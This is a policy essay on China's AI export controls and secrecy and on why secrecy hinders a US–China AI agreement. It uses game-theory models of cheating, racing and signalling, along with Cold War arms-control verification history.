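In the summer, the Commerce Ministry and the state planner met with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The talks covered both open and closed models, although any limits might apply only to future ones, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Two of Reuters' sources described deep worry that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China. In June the US government had ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Mythos and a related model, Fable, though it later lifted the controls on Fable.

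On July 17, days after the Reuters report, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes this as encouragement without conditions. Webster disagrees, pointing out that Xi's next point was about security and keeping AI controllable, and that Chinese leaders have paired development with security for years. He thinks Beijing wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them. The October draft fits his interpretation better, since it includes controls on powerful models and special treatment for open ones.

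Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export a large model's core technology, which includes its weights, source code, architecture design and training methods. This would apply to large models that used at least 10²⁶ calculations in training, have at least two trillion parameters, or rank in the global top ten on some measure of performance or use. ChinaTalk reports that when the draft came out, no released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold and the largest were at about a fifth of it, but four had passed two trillion parameters.

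The top-ten test is the hardest to predict, because the ministry has not said whose rankings count. Safety performance is one possible measure, so a developer could in principle bring its model under export control by publishing excellent safety results.

The draft would not ban open weights. The ministry told reporters that it would not cover technology that is already public, and that open-source releases would get nearly automatic licences (reprinted in IT之家, *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026). Foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an app or over the internet, but installing it on servers abroad would count as an export. The ministry has not published all the details of the automatic licences, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to rely on them yet.

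The registration duty already applies, and it gives the ministry information that foreigners don't get. Registrants must state who will receive the technology, what it will be used for, and its secrecy grade. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licensing, according to a state broadcaster's account quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The broadcaster had an interest in showing that the system worked, but the releases suggest that open release was still possible despite the draft.

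This makes Alibaba's decision in November hard to interpret. Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg report it alongside the ministry's proposal, as part of a wider move by Chinese developers to limit cyber risks. But Alibaba had already released closed models, apparently for commercial reasons, and the proposal did not require it to keep these weights private. Without an explanation from the company, caution about hackers, caution about regulators and the wish to earn more are all plausible motives.

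The security motive is clearer at Tencent and Moonshot, which reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their new models before release. That is a reasonable precaution, but it makes the public model a poorer guide to what the developer can build. If a company keeps a stronger version for itself, outsiders who test the public one will underestimate the company's capabilities. In August, Z.ai instead carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before releasing GLM-5.3's weights.

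### Political system or rivalry

One explanation for this secrecy is that it is part of how China's one-party state governs. China has controlled the travel of nuclear scientists, university researchers and state-company executives for years, so officials already had a method they could use for AI staff. They could also apply it without publishing a rule that anyone could challenge. In its report on the chip restrictions, AFP noted that an investor's widely read post on Chinese AI's "darkest hour" had disappeared from the internet, but did not say who removed it.

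The other explanation is that China is responding to its rivalry with the United States. China added algorithms to its export-control list in 2020, after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app's American business was sold. In 2026 it acted after Meta tried to buy Manus and after Mythos alarmed Chinese officials. The 10²⁶ threshold in the draft also appeared in an American executive order in 2023. The Commerce Ministry says it drew on international practice, and that its controls target no particular country and are meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) give another reason, which is that China used to depend on imported technology and now has core technology of its own to protect.

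China's political system and American chip controls do not fully explain why much of Chinese AI development is closed, because Chinese companies have released many of the world's best open models despite both. The chip controls may even have encouraged these releases, since companies short of chips could still reach foreign users by giving the weights away.

The timing suggests that rivalry explains the new controls on models better than the political system does. Between early 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and October 2026, the political system stayed much the same, while Chinese models improved and American ones came to look more threatening. The travel lists and the military work fit the political explanation better, because that kind of secrecy is older than the AI race. The thin safety reporting is harder to attribute to either cause. xAI, an American company, publishes about as little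 on risks as DeepSeek does, so this kind of silence evidently doesn't require a one-party state.

Beijing's behavior when American pressure eases would be better evidence, but there is little of it so far. Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, but Mint reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says few orders have come and attributes this to China's efforts to build its own chips. If he is right, at least part of the move to domestic chips would probably continue even if relations improved.

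The next year or two may show more clearly what drives Beijing's controls. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, found that Beijing has tended to loosen its control of technology when it felt behind and tighten it when it felt strong. If the new chip restrictions slow Chinese developers down, that pattern predicts that licences will be easy to get and more models will have open weights. If Beijing is mainly reacting to American pressure, tighter controls would be more likely. The final catalogue will be one sign of which is happening, and the number of licences the ministry refuses will be a better one, if the ministry publishes it.

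## How secrecy stands in the way of an agreement

Because China keeps so much of its AI work private, the US government has to decide what to agree to without seeing that work. The Chinese government has the same problem with American laboratories. After an agreement took effect, each government would also be unsure whether the other was keeping to it.

Secrecy makes an agreement harder even before talks begin, because a limit needs a starting point, such as how many chips each country runs or how capable its best model is. If public benchmarks are right, a joint freeze today would leave the United States about half a year ahead, but it might leave the two countries level if a Chinese laboratory has a better model that it hasn't released. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose between racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and pausing.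 In the model, the capability gap between them helps determine whether a pause is in each state's interest, so governments that disagree about the gap may also disagree about whether to pause.

Secrecy also makes an agreement easier to break. Data centres can be hidden or dispersed, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on defeating the checks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for governments to pool their intelligence, but acknowledges that states may struggle to detect secret projects.

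A government that can't see what its rival is doing has to guess, and it usually feels safer overestimating. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that by the time Washington learned the truth in 1961, the United States had built 40 and the Soviet Union four. A government that is ahead, or that has nothing to hide, can say so, but a government with a secret programme would say the same thing.

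### A game of restraint and cheating

A simple repeated game shows how these problems interact. It is an illustration with invented numbers and doesn't estimate anything about the United States or China. Two governments agree to hold back some dangerous kind of AI development, and in every period each decides whether to keep its word. The game has six quantities:

- *c* is what each government gets per period while both hold back.
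- *d* is what a government gets by cheating secretly while the other holds back.
- *r* is what each gets when both race openly.
- *k* is the cost of exposure through inspection, which each pays for as long as the agreement lasts.
- *p* is the chance per period of catching a cheat, after which both race for good.
- δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a government cares about the next period compared with this one.

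A government that always keeps its word gets *c* − *k* every period. Adding up all the periods, each weighted by δ relative to the one before, gives

V = (c − k)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = (c − k) / (1 − δ).

If the government instead cheats for one period, it gets *d* − *k* now. After that it gets *r* forever if caught and V if not, so cheating is worth

d − k + δ[p × r/(1 − δ) + (1 − p) × V].

Restraint holds if V is at least as large as this. Both sides of the comparison include the current period's *k*, which cancels, leaving

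d − c ≤ δp(c − k − r) / (1 − δ).

The left side is what a government gains from one period of cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to lose later. Solving for *p* gives the detection rate the agreement needs:

p ≥ (1 − δ)(d − c) / [δ(c − k − r)], provided that c − k exceeds r.

Cheating for longer doesn't change the condition, because a cheat who hasn't been caught faces the same choice again in the next period. With *c* = 3, *d* = 5 and *r* = 1, the results are:

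| Weight on the next period (δ) | Cost of exposure (k) | Detection needed (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 2 | No rate is enough |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

In the first case, the monitoring can be quite poor. A government that cheated every period would go about nine periods on average before being caught, but cheating still wouldn't be worthwhile because the government would lose the agreement's benefits for a long time afterward. When the loss from exposure is 1, the agreement's advantage over racing is half as large, so detection has to be twice as good to deter cheating. When the loss is 2, restraint is worth no more than racing, and even a government that is certain to be caught loses nothing by cheating.

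In the last case, exposure does the governments no harm, but they care only half as much about each period as about the one before. They might think this way if they expected the race to end soon. Only the certainty of detection would then deter them.

The length of a period also matters, because a side that cheats benefits for a whole period before anyone can respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that agree to slow down but can see each other's internal models only after a delay. A longer delay lets a company build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes breaking the agreement more attractive. In the game above, slower detection would mean longer periods and a lower δ.

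The game also assumes that every detected violation is punished. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. If only half of the detected violations led to a response, the required detection rates would double. The game also leaves out false alarms. If false alarms ended the agreement in one period out of 20 while both sides were honest, the required rate in the first case would rise from 0.11 to about 0.21, because honesty would no longer guarantee that the agreement survived.

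It also leaves out politics: it assumes that both governments are identical, that each controls its companies completely, and that the agreement already exists. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the parties must be seriously open to a deal before it is useful to ask how to enforce it. Better monitoring won't persuade a government to agree if it would rather win than share the benefits of stopping.

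### The transparency–security trade-off

In the game, *p* and *k* are separate numbers, but in practice inspections tend to raise both. An agreement that relied on satellites would hold if they caused no loss from exposure and had a one-in-eight chance of catching a cheat in each period. If inspectors raised that chance to one in five but caused an exposure loss of 1, the agreement would fail, even though cheating had become easier to detect.

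Secrecy about AI research in China raises a problem close to the one that Coe and Vaynman (2019) put at the centre of arms control in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They think fear of cheating explains little by itself, since a state can remove the doubt by letting inspectors in, and they ask why states so often refuse to do so.

In their model, one state might build weapons. The other watches it and can respond with an attack, sanctions or a build-up of its own. The first state chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, which makes secret arming easier to detect but may also show its rival where it is weak. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, and little enough that the watching state isn't tempted to exploit what it learns. If τ is the chance of detecting an attempt to arm, an agreement is possible only when

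τ(minimum for deterrence) ≤ τ ≤ τ(maximum for security).

No level of inspection works when the minimum needed to verify compliance is more than the inspected state will accept. If the other state can learn enough from its own satellites and spies, the two can make a deal without inspections.

In the repeated game, exposure has a cost *k* that only makes the agreement less valuable to the government under inspection. In Coe and Vaynman's model, exposure gives the inspecting government a reason to break the agreement, and that government can't credibly promise to ignore what its inspectors saw. Only one side can arm in the main version of the model, but Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results also hold when both can.

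Coe and Vaynman also conclude that without this trade-off a deal is always possible, however tempting cheating might be. With perfect monitoring, the other side would know about any cheating at once and respond as it would have done without a deal, so the deal would leave nobody worse off militarily. In the repeated game, however, with δ = 0.9 and no cost of exposure, even certain detection cannot sustain a deal once the prize for cheating, *d*, is above 21, because the cheat keeps that prize for one full period. Coe and Vaynman instead assume short periods in which an attempt to arm seldom succeeds right away. Whether that assumption holds for AI would depend on how soon a hidden training run could produce something decisive, which nobody knows yet.

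The trade-off is worse for some technologies than others. Coe and Vaynman compare two hypothetical bans. Inspectors would check a ban on producing nuclear material by visiting a few large plants. To check a ban on turning the material into weapons, they might have to search many military bases for work that is quick and easy to disguise. AI partly resembles both cases. The largest data centres are hard to hide, but the same chips can train a weapons system or serve a shopping app, and a finished model can be copied to another site. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the resulting dilemma for states that want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones.

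Whether a state accepts inspections also depends on what else inspectors might see. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a state that controls its press and keeps the relevant work at military sites than for an open society where civilian firms own the sites. China controls its press, but most of its leading AI developers are civilian companies, and many have already published their models' weights. The United States has a free press, but its companies guard the most capable models in the world, so Chinese inspectors might learn more from American companies than American inspectors would from Chinese ones. Both governments therefore have a serious reason to refuse inspections.

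Political change can sometimes make these obstacles easier to overcome, even when it creates doubt about a rival's intentions. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can enable rivals to agree, according to New Books Network's summary.

### When knowing more makes a race riskier

More openness about capabilities isn't always safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, *x*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *x* − *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

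Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how hostile the teams are. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| Hostility (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both |
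|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When both teams' capabilities are known, the leader takes fewer precautions if its rival is close behind. Its level of safety is its lead divided by the level of hostility, *e*, capped at 1, so with full hostility and a lead of 0.3 it takes only 30% of the possible precautions. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong ones are careful, and when skill matters a lot the winner is usually strong. In the last row, which has less hostility and a bigger reward for skipping precautions, the outcome is safer if the teams also know each other's capabilities. In every row, the safest case is the one in which teams don't know even their own capabilities, which no government could easily arrange.

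In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax that assumption for a race between two states. If *q* is a state's capability minus its safety, state *i* beats state *j* with probability

P = exp(m × qᵢ) / [exp(m × qᵢ) + exp(m × qⱼ)].

The number *m* is the race's "decisiveness", or how reliably a small lead brings victory. A state that is 0.5 ahead wins 62% of the time when *m* is 1 and 95% of the time when *m* is 6. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the result matches the earlier model.

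Knowing each other's capabilities makes a race safer when luck plays a large part and cutting corners gains little, but it can set off a sprint between close rivals when small leads are decisive. For one set of values that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with *e* = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, the effect switches from the first to the second at about *m* = 6. They think early research tends to be less decisive than the final stages of a project, and they cite Sputnik as a case in which one side's public success made the other hurry.

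How this result applies to AI depends on how decisive officials believe a half-year lead is. Better information about Chinese models should calm officials who think such a lead can easily vanish. But those who think it will decide the race might become more reckless if they learn that a rival is only three months behind. Chinese developers already reveal much of this information by releasing their models' weights.

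The rivals cannot make an agreement in either model, which limits what the models can show about diplomacy. Both models also fix each side's capability and how much it knows from the start, and assume that both sides know how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest studying races in which agreements are possible, because information could then let each side base its conduct on the other's. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust when an agreement is needed.

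Armstrong and Emery-Xu's results are compatible with the repeated game because they concern a different kind of knowledge. They describe what happens when rivals know each other's strength, while the repeated game depends on whether each rival knows that the other is keeping its word. Ideally an inspector would report only on whether a country is keeping its word, but a count of chips, for example, also reveals something about its strength.

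Some agreements depend on information about how far each country has progressed. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When technological leadership is very valuable, the pact works only for certain gaps in progress between the two countries. A country that hides its progress may therefore keep the other from seeing that such a deal is possible.

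### Why a promise may not be believed

Game theorists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it. Private assurances between diplomats are the standard example. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider such assurances weak evidence when the stakes are high, but not worthless. Officials who stress the same aims over years of meetings give the other side some information, and both sides can use the meetings to negotiate stronger commitments.

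A costly signal is harder to fake. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, in CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, describe four kinds and apply them to AI:

| Signal | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Publicly promising to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Building large test facilities |
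| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Keeping account of how data centres use AI chips |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it can earn some back | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |

A high price alone doesn't make a signal convincing. Suppose a signal costs *S*, and that being believed is worth *G* to a sincere government and *B* to a bluffing one. The signal tells them apart only if

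B < S ≤ G.

A signal is credible only if it is worth sending for a sincere government but not for a bluffer. Patell and Guest explain why sunk costs can fail this test if AI might give one country overwhelming power. They discuss how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use such power to threaten their survival. A government that secretly planned to dominate would gain even more from being believed than a sincere one, because it would avoid a preventive attack and then dominate. *B* is then larger than *G*, so the bluffer would accept any sunk cost that the sincere government would. Installment costs have the same weakness.

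Tying hands works better because a bluffer is penalized more, but the penalty has to be large enough to matter. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the country gained from it. Other states might have little leverage over a country that had become much stronger than them. Patell and Guest add that a government can change its mind, or be replaced, after making a sincere promise. Chinese promises have the same problems, and foreigners may find it harder to tell whether anyone inside China could punish leaders for breaking one.

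Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising. For example, a government could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke the agreement. In the repeated game with *k* = 1, a deposit worth 10, slightly more than the payoff from three periods of mutual restraint, would lower the required detection rate from 0.22 back to 0.11, ignoring what the money could have earned elsewhere. Someone would still have to detect the cheating and decide that it had happened. Less ambitious signals may also be enough if rivals doubt that AI will give anyone such overwhelming power, since each side then needs only some reassurance.

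Secrecy weakens all of these signals, because the other side has to see what the sender gave up. CSET also warns that transparency meant as a signal can conflict with privacy and security, and that officials may misread a signal if they don't understand the technology. Anthropic's handling of Mythos could be read in more than one way. DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, says the company gave access only to selected partners so that they could use the model for defence. This meant giving up sales of its best model, which customers could reasonably take as a sign of caution. To worried officials in Beijing, it also meant that American organisations had a powerful hacking tool that Chinese ones couldn't use. A Chinese developer that held back a dangerous model without announcing it would avoid that misunderstanding, but nobody in Washington would know that it had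 shown restraint.

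## What arms control with secretive states has shown

During the Cold War, the United States reached arms agreements with the Soviet Union, which kept even the number of its missiles secret. Several of these agreements held for years because each side could watch the other's weapons from outside the country or send inspectors. The ban on biological weapons provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it on a large scale. China has accepted hundreds of inspections under the ban on chemical weapons, but no inspections of its nuclear forces.

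### Counting missile silos from space

When the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969, the Soviet Union did not disclose how many long-range missiles it had. Its generals kept the figures even from their own diplomats. In *Cold Dawn* (1973), a history of the talks, John Newhouse describes a Soviet general asking an American delegate not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians.

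Despite Soviet secrecy, the Americans had good figures on Soviet missiles. Their satellites had photographed the missile fields since the early 1960s, and silos are large and take many months to build. The 1972 SALT agreement therefore limited launchers, which satellites could count. It froze land-based launchers for long-range missiles at 1,054 on the American side and 1,618 on the Soviet side. In Article V, each government agreed to check the other's compliance using its own "national technical means", such as satellites. Each also agreed not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide weapons from it. A treaty limiting missile defences had the same rules and set up a commission where either side could raise suspicions in private.

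Both governments broadly kept to the limits on launchers. But the agreement didn't limit warheads, and both countries put several on each missile. Satellites couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried. SALT II, which the two leaders signed in 1979, dealt with this through a counting rule. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as having several.

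For SALT II, the Soviet Union also handed over figures for its own forces. Its chief negotiator, Vladimir Semyonov, reportedly said that doing so had repealed 400 years of Russian history. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but each government promised not to undercut it as long as the other did the same. President Reagan dropped the American promise in 1986, citing Soviet violations.

One Soviet violation is beyond dispute. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The missile-defence treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward, because one farther inland could help guide a missile defence. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space. It let a group of American congressmen visit in 1987, and in 1989 it admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

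### Measuring underground tests

In 1974 the two governments agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. Soviet tests of that size were impossible to hide, since seismometers around the world picked them up. Their exact size was harder to establish. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield, *Y*, in kilotons, from the magnitude of its seismic waves, *m*:

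m = a + b × log₁₀(Y)

The number *b* is about 0.8, and *a* depends on the rock. The rock under the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of the waves than the rock under the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. The same explosion would therefore register about 0.4 units higher in Kazakhstan. An analyst who used the Nevada formula on a Soviet test would overestimate its yield by a factor of

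10^(0.4/0.8) ≈ 3.2.

The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Seismic waves weaken less under the main Soviet test site than under the Nevada site, so a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 470 if judged by Nevada data. The US government corrected for part of this difference, but many seismologists thought the correction was too small. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, and the treaty remained unratified until 1990.

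In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near both countries' nuclear test sites. By July American scientists were recording about 200 kilometres from the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests, so the scientists recorded earthquakes and other distant events, and the following year they measured chemical explosions of known size. From these recordings they learned how well the local rock carried seismic waves.

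The stations couldn't check the 150-kiloton limit directly, because the Soviet hosts required the Americans to switch them off during nuclear tests, which resumed in 1987. But Americans had now operated instruments close to one of the most secret places in the Soviet Union, which made it harder to argue that Moscow would never allow such access.

The governments went further in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The American team preferred a method called CORRTEX. They lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and calculated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up. The Soviet team preferred seismic measurements. The CORRTEX cables had to be so close to the weapon that they might also pick up signals about its design. The governments therefore later agreed on rules that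 provided for equipment to block such signals, which addressed the trade-off between transparency and security on a small scale.

Under verification rules signed in 1990 for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union could each take their own measurements at any test the other planned to be larger than 50 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to none, and it took effect that December, 16 years after its signing. The treaty appears to have held. In *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had already found Soviet testing consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. But the new inspection rights got little use because the Soviet Union had carried out its last test two months before the treaty took effect, and the United States stopped testing in 1992.

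### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles travelled on trucks, so satellites could easily miss some. A complete ban made checking simpler, because any missile found after the deadline was a violation.

Under the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other lists of the missiles it banned and where they kept them. Inspectors visited the listed sites, watched crews destroy the missiles and could return at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first. They also monitored the gates of one missile factory in each country around the clock. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, and its first stage looked much like that of a banned missile, the SS-20. The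 Americans installed an X-ray machine there to tell the two apart without opening the containers.

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846 by mid-1991. The declarations made under the treaty did not cover everything. In 1990 East Germany revealed that it had missiles of a banned type, which Moscow said it had transferred before the treaty.

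American secrecy limited the inspections too. Washington had proposed letting inspectors visit any suspicious site. When Moscow became willing to agree in 1987, Washington withdrew the proposal, partly because American agencies and defence companies didn't want Soviet inspectors in their facilities.

The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, blames "a certain country", plainly the United States, for abandoning both this treaty and the one on missile defences. It does not mention the accusation against Russia.

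### The ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people and claimed to make vaccines and other medical products. Satellites could photograph its buildings but not show what was growing in the fermenters inside.

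In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and in 1988 Soviet doctors travelled to the United States to present that explanation. It persuaded some scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who called it plausible.

Meselson was able to investigate in Sverdlovsk in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. He and his colleagues interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been in the daytime on April 2, 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, and animals had died in villages farther along the same line. Russian pathologists had also kept tissue samples that showed the victims had inhaled the bacteria. The team's 1994 paper in *Science* reported at least 66 deaths. By then President Boris Yeltsin had said publicly that the military had caused the outbreak.

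The West learned how large the programme was mainly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British officials pressed Moscow about his account mostly in private, to avoid weakening Mikhail Gorbachev. This supports NIPP's point that governments often put other interests ahead of responding to a violation.

In January 1991 an American and British team visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw equipment that made little sense for vaccines, and their hosts answered questions evasively. A Soviet team then toured American sites. Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat scientist on the Soviet team, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that until this trip he had believed the United States also had a secret biological weapons programme. Secrecy may therefore have prolonged a Soviet belief that helped to justify the Soviet programme.

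In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to further visits, starting with civilian sites. Western teams went to Russia in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited Western sites, including some owned by the drug company Pfizer. The governments never agreed on rules for visiting military laboratories, and the visits stopped. A room could be cleaned before visitors arrived, and a large fermenter could have a lawful use. Without an agreed list of what each site should contain, visitors couldn't settle their suspicions.

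Attempts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft after years of negotiation. It argued that the inspections would miss cheating and endanger biodefence and industrial secrets. China's white paper supports a binding agreement with "an effective verification mechanism", so on this subject China officially wants more inspection than the United States has accepted.

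### China's record

China has also accepted many inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Members declare plants that handle certain chemicals, and an international organisation in The Hague inspects them. By its own count in the white paper, China had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, more than any other country, and 508 were of civilian industrial plants. The convention protects trade secrets by letting a plant cover equipment or restrict where inspectors go, as long as it finds another way to answer their questions.

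These visits don't prove full compliance. The US State Department has said in recent reports that it can't certify China's compliance, citing research on drugs and toxins that could have military uses. But China accepts regular foreign inspections of private and state-owned industry, at least when the same rules apply to every member and the inspections don't reveal how to defeat its most important weapons.

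US government assessments cited in China Books Review's *the bomb is back* (2026) put China's nuclear arsenal at about 200 warheads in 2019 and 600 by 2025, with more than 1,000 expected by 2030. China doesn't publish its own figure. Part of the logic, according to the nuclear strategist Wu Riqiang, is that once China could deliver its weapons, and mobility and concealment gave them some chance of surviving an attack, its adversaries would believe that it could retaliate.

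A simple formula shows why concealment matters more to a small nuclear power. Suppose that a country has *N* warheads, an attacker can find a share *f* of them, and the attacker destroys each one it finds with probability *h*. The expected number left is

N × (1 − f × h).

With *h* = 0.9, an arsenal of 200 warheads would have 110 left if the attacker could find half of them, but only 29 if it could find 95%. Missile defences might stop some of those 29, which helps explain why the white paper objects so strongly to American ones. If the attacker found 95% of a larger arsenal, 87 warheads would survive out of 600, and 725 out of 5,000. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that China's argument becomes weaker as its arsenal grows.

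The argument is also a better reason to hide where weapons are than how many there are. China could publish a total without revealing any locations. In its white paper, China instead says that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and that openness about intentions and policies has "the most practical significance". It points to its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which American officials can't check by counting weapons. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) notes that the white paper gives only limited insight into why China is building up its forces.

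Foreigners still learn a good deal about China's nuclear forces. In a chapter of Carnegie's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, Wu describes official disclosures, such as military parades and visits by American defence secretaries to the headquarters of China's missile forces. Other information comes out by accident. In 2014 a provincial environmental office mentioned the DF-41 missile in a progress report on its website, apparently the first official confirmation that the missile existed. After the news spread, the website went offline. Wu also considers some foreign estimates of China's arsenal accurate enough for policy analysis.

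Unlike secretive nuclear states, many Chinese AI developers publish their models. Hiding a weak model also wouldn't protect it from attack the way hiding a weak nuclear arsenal can. The nuclear argument for secrecy would apply better to hidden data centres, if Beijing feared that someone might sabotage or bomb them.

### Nuclear talks since 2023

American and Chinese arms control officials met in Washington on November 6, 2023, for the first such talks since the Obama administration. The United States wanted details of China's nuclear forces and advance notice of missile launches. An American official quoted in Reuters' *US says China reveals little in arms control talks* said the Chinese delegation gave no substantive response and the Americans had learned nothing new. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the exchange "in-depth, candid and constructive" in its readout, *China and the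 United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023).

China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in July 2024. A Chinese spokesman blamed continued American arms sales to Taiwan, and an American spokesman replied that linking the two subjects undermined stability (Liang, 2024, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*). China held Washington fully responsible (Xinhua, 2024, *China: US responsible for breakdown in arms control consultations*). Kulacki (2024) suspects in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* that China had other reasons too, including the disappointing results of earlier official and unofficial talks. Some communication continued, and two months later China told several countries in advance that it would fire a long-range missile into the Pacific.

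American and Chinese officials talked again in 2026, quietly and on the sidelines of larger meetings. Much of the discussion concerned an American accusation, which China denies, that China carried out a 10-ton nuclear explosion in June 2020. The United States says China muffled the test by setting it off in an empty cavern. Such a small explosion is hard to confirm. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that the international monitoring network can detect explosions of about 500 tons, and that Washington has proposed radiation and seismic sensors as a further check.

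In October, CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* reported that Chinese officials had suggested that the two countries visit each other's nuclear laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied proposing this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). CNN's source may have been wrong, or Beijing may not have wanted the idea attributed to it.

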